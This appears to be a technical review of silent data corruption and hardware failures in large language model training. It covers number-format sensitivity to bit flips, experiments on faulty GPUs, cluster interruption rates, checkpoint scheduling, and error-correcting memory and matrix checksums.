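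The team used two tests on GPT-2 Medium to see whether these differences affect what a model can do. The Children's Book Test asks for a missing word in a story, and the Winograd Schema Challenge asks what a pronoun refers to. The spike-and-degrade models did badly on both. The spike-and-recover and gradual-drift models scored somewhat lower than fault-free models, despite having nearly normal perplexity. This last result is the most worrying because monitoring the loss would have missed it, but it is also the least certain, since two healthy training runs can produce models with somewhat different scores.

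The NaN check turned many crashes into recoveries. In FP16 runs with error rates of 0.05 or more, it changed the most common failure from a crash to spike-and-recover. It also reduced the loss of quality among surviving runs, but in the worst cases perplexity was still about 600 per cent above normal in FP16 and about 400 per cent above normal in BF16.

Checking whether the loss is finite can't detect a wrong value that is still finite. It also misses a NaN that arises in the backward pass, which runs after the loss is computed. Unless the software also checks the gradients, that NaN enters the weights, and skipping later steps doesn't remove it.

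### Why the number format matters

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format, followed by BF16 and FP16, based only on how much perplexity varied among the runs that finished. Ranking the formats by crashes reverses the order, as the results for GPT-2 Small show.

| Format | Unchanged | Perplexity changed | Crashed | Changed, as share of surviving runs | Largest factor from one flipped exponent bit |
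|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% | 13.2% | 65,536 |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 8.6% | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% | 0.9% | 256 (E4M3) or 65,536 (E5M2) |

The better format depends on whether the operator is more worried about a crash or a degraded model. A crash wastes time, but someone notices it, whereas a degraded model may go into use undetected.

BF16 has a wider range than FP16, which contradicts the explanation that Tyagi and colleagues give for these results. They attribute FP16's quality losses to a wide range that allows large but finite errors, and they argue that BF16's eight exponent bits reduce the worst effect of a flipped bit. Tung and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same bit layouts and describe FP16 as less prone to extreme changes than BF16. The inference experiments of Sun and colleagues are consistent with that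 conclusion.

A better explanation may be that BF16's errors are often too large for training to continue. When the top exponent bit of 0.5 flips, BF16 gives 1.7 × 10^38. Squaring that overflows even FP32 to infinity, and later operations such as infinity minus infinity give NaN. The same flip in FP16 gives 32,768, whose square is about a billion. FP32 can store that, so training continues with a badly wrong number. This would explain BF16's higher crash rate and FP16's larger share of degraded models. However, FP16 can't store results above 65,504 and so overflows much sooner than BF16, which counts against this explanation.

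A flipped bit in FP8's E4M3 format can multiply a number by 256 at most, which fits the small changes in perplexity. The bit layout doesn't explain why FP8 had the most crashes, because only two of E4M3's 256 bit patterns mean NaN, a smaller share than the 3 per cent of FP16 patterns that mean NaN or infinity. The crashes may come from converting 16-bit numbers to FP8. Software usually converts only the inputs of a matrix multiplication to FP8 and keeps the outputs in 16 bits. If these runs did so, many faults corrupted 16-bit numbers, and converting one that is too large for FP8 can produce a NaN, depending on the software.

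The choice of error patterns adds to the uncertainty. Tyagi and colleagues gave single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit ones, although single-bit flips were a minority in NVIDIA's gate-level study. This is odd, because six researchers worked on both studies. This weighting could bias the results in either direction. An error with several wrong bits has more chances to include a harmful one, but the gate-level study found that exponent bits fail less often than mantissa bits and that many wrong values are zeros, which are never larger in magnitude than the correct value.

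### Training on real faulty machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, avoided such modelling choices by using machines with real defects. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, some after a period of normal service, then paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. A compiler fixed the order of all calculations, so healthy machines gave results identical to the last bit and any difference came from a fault.

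Error rates varied enormously between machines. The worst one got 2.9 per cent of the forward results in the attention layers wrong, on average, while another made about one error in 10^14 values in a single type of calculation. Three made no errors in this test. Errors came in bursts, and on the two worst machines they were especially frequent in the first few steps. Some wrong values differed from the correct ones by a factor of more than a trillion, presumably because the correct values were almost zero.

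The effect on the gradients was small. On every machine, the combined size of all the gradient errors in a step was at most 5.1 per cent of the combined size of the correct gradients.

To see how errors build up, Ma and colleagues trained a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 8B for 2,500 steps on each machine. The loss curves were nearly identical to those from the healthy machine, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's weights. The drift was about equally fast on most machines, however often they made errors. One machine made no errors until step 450, after which its weights also drifted quickly. They conclude that a fault starts the drift by changing the weights slightly, and ordinary training then widens the difference.

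On this account, drift alone is not damage, because training the same model on the same data in a different order also changes its weights. Ma and colleagues compared the two effects by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an existing language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set of maths questions, using a different data order on a healthy machine changed 57 per cent of the answers, and training on one of the faulty machines changed 42 per cent. Both models were about as accurate as the one trained on a healthy machine with the original data order. The lower scores of the drifted GPT-2 models would be stronger evidence of harm if the same comparison had been made for them.

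In one case, real hardware faults seriously damaged a model. During fine-tuning on a set of reading questions, the loss jumped on several machines and usually came back down. On one machine the jump came near the end, and the finished model answered none of the test questions correctly, while the model from the healthy machine answered 91 per cent correctly. The same faulty machine produced normal models on other question sets.

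In these experiments, each model trained entirely on one faulty machine, so averaging did not dilute the errors. The experiments may still have understated how often the machines fail, because comparing results after every layer slowed the machines down, and one of them made far fewer errors under this lighter load.

### When training is most vulnerable

Three of the same researchers followed up by testing different training settings on 12 faulty machines (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*). With standard settings, the final loss was never more than 0.5 per cent worse than on a healthy machine. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, the loss exceeded that margin on five machines, and training on one machine failed completely.

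Raising Adam's constant β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 had a similar effect, and six machines did worse. The researchers attribute both results to less stable training, since the loss also spiked more often on the healthy machine. Adam's formulas also suggest a more direct reason. With β₁ at 0.9, the higher β₂ increases the most that a huge gradient can move a weight in one step from 0.45 to 3.2 times the learning rate.

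Training was especially vulnerable during warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually to its target. The researchers also started the faulty machines, at the high learning rate, from a healthy model that had already completed warm-up. None ended significantly worse, although they trained for 4,000 steps, nearly as many as before. Tyagi and colleagues also found that faults did more damage when they began earlier, but in their runs an early fault also had more time to act. The experiment with real machines better separates the effect of when a fault begins from the effect of how long it lasts.

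Checking for NaNs does not always prevent training from failing. When one machine trained the widest of three models, the gradients spiked, the loss rose slowly and then NaNs appeared. Pei and colleagues repeated the run and skipped every step that contained a NaN. Training still failed after about 1,500 steps because the check did not catch huge but finite gradients.

### Which bits and which calculations

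Researchers can't place a real defect in a chosen bit or calculation, so they have to simulate faults to study their effects in detail. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults into the machine instructions that multiply matrices on a single NVIDIA L40S GPU. Their tool flipped one bit of an input just before an instruction ran and restored it afterwards. They trained small Llama-type models in BF16 and, in most tests, injected faults in about one in ten training steps.

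Occasional flips in the sign bit, the mantissa bits and the three lowest exponent bits had no measurable effect on the final loss. Flips in those three exponent bits change a number by factors of 2, 4 and 16. Flips in the next two, which change it by factors of 256 and 65,536, raised the loss, and flips in the top three produced NaNs. The results were the same whichever SM had the fault.

The backward pass was far more sensitive to faults than the forward pass. Forward faults caused spikes in the loss or attention scores, but the model soon recovered. Backward faults produced gradients with a combined size of up to 10^19. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to gradients often being tiny and having more zeros among their exponent bits, which makes a flip more likely to enlarge them. For example, one flipped bit can turn a gradient of about one millionth into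 0.06.

This seems to contradict Tyagi and colleagues' finding that forward faults are among the most harmful and weight-gradient faults are nearly harmless. Two differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement. Altenbernd and colleagues used only one GPU, so no averaging across GPUs diluted faults in the weight gradients. Flipping the top exponent bit also produced NaNs in almost all the matrix multiplications they tested, including those in the forward pass. If the forward-pass crashes in the GPT-2 runs came mainly from NaNs, then in both studies a forward fault tended either to produce a NaN or to fade. In both, some backward-pass faults also did lasting harm.

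Most training software clips gradients, scaling them all down by the same factor if their combined size exceeds a threshold. Without clipping, a single corrupted gradient permanently stopped its weight from training. The gradient's square was too large for the number format, so Adam's v became infinite and every later update to that weight was zero. Clipping prevented this, but when the combined size was infinite, the scaling factor became zero and erased every gradient, so the optimizer continued in its old direction. In a large cluster, one faulty GPU could waste the work of all the others in that step.

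Altenbernd and colleagues varied the frequency of faults in one of the most sensitive backward calculations.

| Steps with a fault | Final loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 74 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 | 74 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 | 76 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 | 118 |
| Every step | 7.38 | 1,600 |

With faults at one step in 100, perplexity rose by 3 per cent. Tyagi and colleagues would have counted a rise of that size as a change, but they saw none at that fault rate. It is unsurprising that a lower rate had an effect here, since this experiment targeted a harmful bit in a sensitive place, while theirs spread faults over the whole model. A fault lasting one step had no measurable effect on the final loss, and one lasting nine steps raised it by 0.05.

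This difference between a single error and a repeated one limits what studies of transient faults can show. *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest such study. According to a comparison by Tyagi and colleagues, it included more than 300,000 runs, with faults in forward results, gradients and the optimizer's stored averages, and took over 5,000 hours. That is roughly one minute per run, compared with an hour and a half for each GPT-2 run. This many runs can show which single faults crash training or disturb it immediately, but runs this short can't show a slow decline over thousands of steps.

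### From small models to frontier training

None of these experiments trained a model with more than about 8 billion weights. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, and Meta trained it on up to 16,000 H100s.

The evidence on how model size affects sensitivity to faults is mixed. Perplexity changed in 11.0 per cent of FP16 runs with GPT-2 Small and 13.8 per cent with GPT-2 Medium. In longer tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, faults raised the loss by 0.11 in a model with 60 million weights, by 0.12 in one with 350 million and by 0.08 in one with 1.3 billion. These differences are too small and inconsistent to predict what happens in models several hundred times the size.

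Pei and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they trained models of different sizes on the same faulty machines. Almost all the runs ended within 0.13 per cent of the healthy loss. The exception was a run of the widest model, which represents each token as a list of 6,144 numbers and produced NaNs on one machine. The same machine made no errors with a width of 2,304 and only harmless ones with 4,096. The two wider models both have roughly 5 billion weights, because the widest has half as many layers. Width, or the load that wide matrices put on the chip, therefore seems to matter more than total size. On another machine, errors appeared only when the width rose from 1,024 to 2,048. Experiments with small models may therefore miss defects that a frontier model would trigger, though this conclusion rests on two machines.

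In a larger cluster, averaging over more copies of the model dilutes an error in a weight gradient further, but each additional GPU is another possible source of a NaN that affects all copies. N in e/N is the number of copies, not GPUs, so in a cluster of 16,000 GPUs where each copy occupies 128 of them, N is only 125. The GPUs that share a copy exchange forward outputs and input gradients, so an error can spread through the whole group before averaging. Tyagi and colleagues tested only one way of dividing the work and left the others to future research.

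The fault rates in these experiments are also far above those reported in production. Google, for instance, estimated one silent data corruption event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Isolated errors at that rate should do no lasting harm unless one produces a NaN that gets into the weights. A GPU that corrupts at least one step in 20 without producing a NaN is more dangerous, because the loss curve may look normal until training has finished.

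## How often accelerators fail in large clusters

Few companies or universities that run thousands of accelerators publish their failure records. Most of those that do count interruptions, the events that stop a training job, so crashes are much better documented than silent errors.

### Interruptions per GPU-hour

The best-known record of these failures is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). While training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. About 78 per cent had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), 30.1 per cent of the interruptions came from GPU faults, including errors in NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and 17.2 per cent came from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Meta attributed six interruptions (1.4 per cent) to silent data corruption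 (SDC), or one every nine days.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer breakdown from a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe connections | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
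| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and SDC | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 20 | 2.9% |

Faulty GPU computation was the top cause until Meta fixed specific problems and removed malfunctioning GPUs. Many of the drive failures came from a single firmware bug. A table like this partly reflects which problems the operator hasn't fixed yet, so it is a poor guide to which parts will fail in other clusters.

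Clusters of different sizes are easier to compare in GPU-hours per interruption. For Llama 3, this is 16,384 GPUs × 1,296 hours / 419 interruptions, or about 51,000 GPU-hours, which is nearly six years for one GPU. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives counts for two older runs, BLOOM and OPT. For newer hardware, Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the 504 B200s that trained the language model Solar Open. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's cluster of Blackwell GPUs in Ohio, which trained its Muse Wonder models.

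| Training run | GPUs | Reported interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 a week | 32,000 to 65,000 |
| OPT | 992 | more than 40 in two weeks | under 8,400 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 |
| Meta's recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 83,000 (with 8 GPUs per server) |
| Solar Open | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 39,000 |
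| Muse Wonder | not stated | not stated | 47,000, later over 54,000 |

Apart from OPT, whose count includes causes outside the hardware, these figures all lie within a factor of three of each other. The Solar Open figure is the least certain because it is based on only 17 failures, and the true value could be anywhere from about 24,000 to 67,000. Interruptions per hour show no clear trend from the oldest GPUs to the newest, but interruptions per calculation have become rarer because newer GPUs do far more calculations in an hour.

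New hardware can be much less reliable at first. The Russian news site ServerNews reports in *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta* (2026) that Prometheus initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, or one every 192 GPU-hours. Within a year Meta cut this to about 11 a day, or one every 17,500 GPU-hours. This interval is still only about a third of Meta's own figure for the Muse Wonder runs, so the two figures probably cover different periods or count different events.

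### Memory compared with other parts

NVIDIA's driver records GPU errors under numeric codes called XIDs. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analysed 855 days of these records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The main results cover 848 A40 and A100 GPUs in 206 servers, but not Delta's H100s, which were still new and little used.

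| Error | Count | Hours between errors, per server | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error that the GPU failed to contain | 38,905 | 109 | GPU needs a reset |
| Memory management error, such as an invalid access | 18,876 | 224 | Often ends the job |
| NVLink error | 2,987 | 1,415 | Job fails in 66% of cases |
| GPU system processor stops responding | 2,136 | 1,979 | GPU unusable in over 99% of cases |
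| Lost contact with the power management unit | 128 | 33,024 | Job fails in 97% of cases |
| Two wrong bits in one memory word | 32 | 132,098 | GPU stays usable in 70.6% of cases |
| GPU loses its connection to the server | 31 | 136,359 | GPU needs a reset |

The GPU system processor is a small helper chip that takes over tasks from the driver. In one case, it stopped responding and the server was out of service for 23 hours.

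Cui and colleagues conclude that GPU memory is over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the hardware. They compare 162 memory events with 5,282 errors in the helper processors and connections. They exclude all 38,905 uncontained memory errors because nearly all came from a few GPUs. One GPU produced 99 per cent of them. Excluding only that GPU would leave about 550 memory events, making memory about ten times more reliable than the rest. With every error included, memory is about seven times less reliable than the rest.

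HBM was the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Memory errors were also the most common type of failure at ByteDance, accounting for 38.9 per cent of failures compared with 1.7 per cent for NVLink, according to a breakdown that Lablup quotes. In Lablup's own cluster, however, five of the 17 failures involved NVLink and two involved memory.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each operator counts. Delta's figures are for logged errors, including many NVLink errors that do no harm because the link detects damaged data and resends it, whereas Meta counts stopped jobs. The hardware also differs, as nearly half of Delta's GPUs are A40s, which don't use HBM.

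### Why counts of silent errors are too low

These statistics include an SDC only if it has a visible effect and an engineer traces that effect to the hardware. Meta's investigations of numerical errors took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. A much smaller jump in the same weights might have gone unnoticed. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, ByteDance's monitoring system looks for fivefold jumps in the loss or the size of the gradients. It can therefore also miss smaller errors.

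Error-correcting memory can't detect that a number was already wrong when the arithmetic unit produced it. Ma and colleagues trace most silent data corruptions in large training runs to latent defects, and Tyagi and colleagues add that training a language model loads a chip so heavily that it can activate defects that factory stress tests miss. When a silent error later causes a crash, the operator may record the crash as a software bug.

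Counting interruptions can also exaggerate the number of defective chips. The 37 numerical interruptions in Meta's job came from seven servers. If each server had one bad GPU, about one GPU in 4,600 was defective. ZenML's *LLMOps database* cites a higher figure from Meta's research, roughly one fault per thousand devices. The lower share in the training job is unsurprising because Meta had already removed many misbehaving GPUs.

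The same summary contrasts this rate with one fault per million devices for errors caused by cosmic rays, but it gives no time period, so the comparison is hard to interpret. At 100 FIT, roughly the rate that Google's beam test implies for a TPU on the ground, a million chips would have a particle-induced SDC every ten hours. Google estimates one SDC event every week or two for Gemini but hasn't published the number of TPUs, so this estimate can't be converted into a rate per chip.

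Meta's two training jobs allow a rough comparison. Engineers identified one SDC per 3.5 million GPU-hours in the Llama 3 run, and one numerical error or SDC per 1.5 million GPU-hours in the 32,000-GPU job. The higher rate in the second job could reflect worse chips, better detection or the broader category of errors counted.

Chip makers can better measure defect rates because they receive faulty chips from many customers. They have little commercial reason to publish these rates, which would give competitors and buyers information about manufacturing quality. A published rate would also need a description of the test used, since longer tests at more voltages and temperatures find more defects.

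### Failure rates in larger clusters

Suppose that each of N GPUs fails independently, on average once every M hours, and that any failure stops the whole job. One GPU contributes 1/M failures per hour and N GPUs contribute N/M, so

time between failures ≈ M / N

At the Llama 3 rate of one failure per 51,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes. Meta plans to expand Prometheus to about a million GPUs working in lockstep. Even at the improved rate of one failure per 54,000 GPU-hours, a job that used all of them and stopped at every failure would run for only about three minutes at a time.

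A commentary titled *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters* describes this kind of model as "a pile of nodes connected in series". Measured failures don't always follow it. Nebius' *Fault-tolerant training* quotes figures from Meta's research clusters that put the time between failures at 7.9 hours for 1,024 GPUs, 1.8 hours for 16,384 and 14 minutes for 131,072. The last two fit the formula almost exactly, perhaps because at least the largest is a projection. But scaling from the 1,024-GPU figure would give 30 minutes for 16,384 GPUs, not 1.8 hours.

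The assumption that servers fail independently and at equal rates is weak. At Lablup, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from training. When a few bad servers cause most failures, the average failure rate depends heavily on how quickly the operator removes them.

### How often to save a checkpoint

To avoid starting again after every failure, training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's state. Saving too often wastes time on copying, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If a checkpoint takes C minutes, the software saves one every τ minutes and failures are M minutes apart, the share of time lost is approximately

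C/τ + τ/(2M)

The second term assumes that a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

τ = √(2CM)

For Llama 3, M is 186 minutes. If a checkpoint took two minutes, the best interval between checkpoints would be √(2 × 2 × 186), or about 27 minutes. Saving would then take 7.3 per cent of the time and repeated work another 7.3 per cent. Meta reported more than 90 per cent effective training time, so its checkpoints probably paused the GPUs for less than a minute each.

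The next table applies the same formula to other cluster sizes, using 51,000 GPU-hours per failure throughout.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Best interval and loss, 2-minute checkpoint | Best interval and loss, 10-second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 49 hours | 109 minutes, 4% | 31 minutes, 1% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 27 minutes, 15% | 8 minutes, 4% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 11 minutes, 36% | 3 minutes, 10% |
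| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | no useful progress | 1 minute, 33% |

The formula is accurate only when saving a checkpoint takes much less time than the gap between failures, so the largest losses in the table are rough estimates. The table also leaves out the time needed to restart, which becomes the bigger problem in very large clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

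For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, one study put the time between failures at 18 minutes and the stall after each failure at ten minutes. That leaves eight minutes of training out of every 18, an effective training time of 44 per cent. The study's method restarts only the group of GPUs that holds the same copy of the model as the failed one, while the other groups continue with slightly less data per step. The returning group copies the current weights from the others and contributes a gradient of zero in its first step, which brings all the copies back into agreement. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised effective training time to 80 per cent. Tests with 256 GPUs showed no significant loss of model quality.

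The size of the improvement depends on the 18-minute figure, which is hard to reconcile with the same team's data. If servers have eight GPUs each, the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job scales to one failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. The old method would then keep the cluster training 80 per cent of the time, and the new one 94 per cent. The larger cluster may have failed more often than this estimate, for example because its network spans several buildings, but Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference.

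### Spare accelerators

Restarting is faster when replacement hardware is already waiting. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run with 60 working servers and four spares, in which hardware problems occurred almost every week. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 working servers. Based on servers that were available 99.5 per cent of the time, Cui and colleagues projected that large jobs would need 5 to 20 per cent more GPUs than they use. Raising availability to 99.9 per cent would reduce the extra capacity needed by three quarters.

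Meta keeps spare GPUs within each group of 72 connected by NVLink. According to ServerNews, which draws on The Register's coverage of Meta's post, 64 GPUs in each group work and eight are spares, so more than 11 per cent of the GPUs in Prometheus are broken or idle. Without spares, one broken GPU could stop training on all 72. A failure still interrupts the job, but a spare can replace the broken GPU immediately.

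Eight spares are more than would be needed if GPUs failed independently. If each GPU were out of service 0.5 per cent of the time, as servers on Delta were, all 72 would be working at once only 70 per cent of the time, but two spares would be enough 99.4 per cent of the time. Meta may have chosen 64 because a model is easy to divide evenly among 64 GPUs, or because one fault in a shared board or connection can disable several GPUs at once. Either way, the 11 per cent of GPUs kept as spares mostly reflects the spare capacity needed to keep the cluster running, and is a poor guide to how many GPUs are defective.

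### Finding and repairing the fault

Operators try to catch bad machines before jobs run on them. Meta's research clusters run health checks every five minutes and remove a server immediately after a severe failure. Netflix combines several layers of health checks with automatic repairs and fault-tolerant training, according to InfoQ's *Netflix Treats GPU Reliability as a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026). Finding chips that silently miscalculate requires special tests.

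GPU failures are hard to predict. Lablup compared 751 measurements, including temperatures and error counts, before ten GPU failures and found that none reliably predicted a failure on its own. Some GPUs also slow down without failing. Because all the GPUs wait for one another in every training step, one slow GPU delays the whole job. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59 per cent of large jobs had this problem and took about a third longer on average.

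When a job hangs, thousands of healthy GPUs may be waiting for one that has stopped. Meta's diagnostic software first identifies which group communication is blocking the others, then which GPU in that group failed to join or stopped partway through. If the job is only slow, the software picks out the GPU that spends the least time communicating, because the slow GPU joins last and doesn't have to wait for the others. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs, and the software identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of them.

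Automatic restarts can help too, although the evidence is limited. At Lablup, four of 12 series of automatic retries (33.3 per cent) got training running again, compared with 12.5 per cent for manual recovery. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. Operators may have stepped in mainly when the failure was harder to fix, which would make the automatic method look better than it is.

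When a server fails, technicians often can't tell which of its more than 100 replaceable parts is faulty, and replacing the wrong one means repeating hours of tests. Google's HardwareDx uses a neural network and a language model to suggest the faulty part, as the journalist 최 (2026) describes in *고장 난 GPU, AI가 먼저 원인 찾는다*. It represents the server as a map of connected parts and attaches sensor readings, test results and error logs to each one. If two GPUs that share a PCIe switch disappear at the same time, for example, it ranks the switch above the GPUs as the likely cause.

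Google compared HardwareDx with its older system of hand-written rules in 2,567 TPU repairs and 225 H100 repairs. The average repair time was 16.1 per cent shorter with HardwareDx for TPUs and 18.3 per cent shorter for H100s. The H100 result is less certain because it is based on far fewer repairs. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with 0.5 per cent out of service, cutting downtime by 18.3 per cent would return about 90 GPUs to service.

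## Detecting and correcting accidental faults

A technician can replace a faulty GPU only after the fault has been detected. Crashes are easy to notice, but detecting silent errors requires checks, all of which use memory, computing time or spare hardware. Some checks work well for errors caused by particle strikes but fail for those caused by damaged circuits.

### Error-correcting memory

Data-centre GPUs store extra bits alongside the data in most of their memory. The usual error-correcting code (ECC) is SECDED ("single error correction, double error detection"), which corrects one flipped bit in each word of memory and detects two.

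A small version with four data bits has seven bits in total, numbered 1 to 7. Bits 1, 2 and 4 are check bits, and each covers its own group of bits.

| Check bit | Bits in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The memory sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of ones. If bit 6 flips, groups 2 and 4 become odd, and their sum, 6, is the position of the bit to correct. An eighth bit makes the number of ones in the whole word even. If bits 3 and 5 both flip, groups 2 and 4 also become odd, but the whole word stays even, which reveals a double error. Without the eighth bit, the circuit would have flipped bit 6 and added a third error. Three flips make the whole word odd, just as one flip does, so the circuit may change a correct bit and report that it has corrected the error. A 64-bit word needs eight extra bits, or 12.5 per cent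 more memory.

ECC can't catch a number that was already wrong when it reached memory. It also leaves some GPU storage unprotected, such as temporary buffers near the registers and local memories, according to Gnad and colleagues. A permanently stuck memory cell uses up the correction for its word, so ECC can't correct one more flip there. GPUs therefore stop using bad memory pages and replace bad rows with spare ones. Deliberate attacks on memory are harder for ECC to handle because an attacker can try to flip several bits in the same word.

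Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance found no relation between a GPU's count of ECC errors and its silent errors, and they ruled out memory as the source of the silent errors. Another ByteDance team, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes an exception in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. A GPU saved a number during the forward pass and read it back with one wrong bit during the backward pass. SECDED should have corrected this, but ECC reported nothing. The team suspects that ECC itself failed, though the bit could also have flipped in an unprotected buffer on the way to or from memory.

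### What ECC achieves in a neutron beam

Gnad and colleagues ran the same networks in a neutron beam with ECC on and off. ECC cut the rate of silent data corruptions (SDCs) by 60 to 90 per cent, but the share of SDCs that changed the network's answer rose for some networks and fell for others. The important measure is the rate of SDCs that change the answer, which is the overall SDC rate multiplied by this share.

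Suppose YOLOv1 has 100 SDCs without ECC. Eight of them are critical. With ECC, the same number of neutrons causes only 20 SDCs, but 61.1 per cent of those, or about 12, are critical. The next table repeats this calculation for all six networks.

| GPU and network | SDCs with ECC, per 100 without | Critical share with ECC | Critical SDCs without ECC | Critical SDCs with ECC | Change in crashes and other DUEs |
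|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler, YOLOv1 | 20 | 61.1% | 8.0 | 12.2 | × 1.1 |
| Kepler, Faster R-CNN | 10 | 25.0% | 5.5 | 2.5 | × 1.4 |
| Kepler, ResNet-200 | 20 | 15.5% | 8.0 | 3.1 | × 1.5 |
| Ampere, ViT B16-224 | 40 | 2.4% | 7.7 | 1.0 | × 1.5 |
| Ampere, ViT B16-384 | 30 | 3.9% | 8.0 | 1.2 | × 1.6 |
| Ampere, ViT L14-224 | 20 | 10.0% | 37.3 | 2.0 | × 2.4 |

With ECC, critical errors became rarer for five of the six networks, by a factor of nearly 19 for the largest vision transformer. The total fell for these five even though, as Gnad and colleagues state, ECC cannot reduce the number of critical errors from unprotected units.

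YOLOv1 is the exception. Rounding doesn't explain the result, because even if the published ratio of 0.2 were as low as 0.15, 0.15 × 61.1 would be 9.2, still above the original 8.0. Chance might explain it, because beam tests collect few errors, especially with ECC on, and 61.1 per cent equals 11 out of 18. If the counts were that small, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 36 to 83 per cent, and 0.2 × 36 is 7.2, slightly below 8.0. It is hard to see how ECC could create critical errors, so the safest reading is that it gave YOLOv1 no measurable protection against them.

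Crashes and other detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs) became more common for every network, by up to 2.4 times. A double error that would have gone undetected now stops the program. In a car with a backup system, stopping is usually better than continuing with an undetected error.

Gnad and colleagues also propose selective ECC, which protects only the weights whose corruption would change the network's answer. Software injects faults into a sample of the network's bits, and a machine-learning model then predicts which of the remaining bits are critical. In their calculations, the share of memory errors that were critical fell from 1.77 to 0.03 per cent for LeNet-5 and from 8.44 to 0.01 per cent for ResNet-18. These figures are theoretical and exclude all faults in arithmetic and control circuits, so they aren't evidence that selective ECC would outperform ordinary ECC in a radiation beam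 test. Buyers of commercial GPUs can't choose which memory words the built-in ECC covers, so selective ECC is better suited to custom chips or software-managed codes.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) checks the arithmetic itself. Let matrix A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C = AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

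We can work out the row and column totals of C without computing C. The columns of A add up to (4, 6), and multiplying this row by B gives the column totals of C, 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by this column gives the row totals of C, 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. Suppose a fault changes the 50 in C to 58.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual total | Expected total |
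|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 58 | 101 | 93 |
| Actual total | 62 | 80 | | |
| Expected total | 62 | 72 | | |

Row 2 and column 2 are both too large by 8. The error is where they cross, and subtracting 8 restores the 50.

ABFT can also correct several errors in a single row, because each column total then gives the size of one error. It cannot correct a 3-by-3 patch of wrong values, like those from stuck bits in simulated H100 tensor cores, because six totals are not enough to determine nine unknown errors. The software then has to recompute the tile, preferably on another processor block. ABFT also misses a weight that was wrong before the software computed the checksums, because both sides of the comparison use the same wrong weight.

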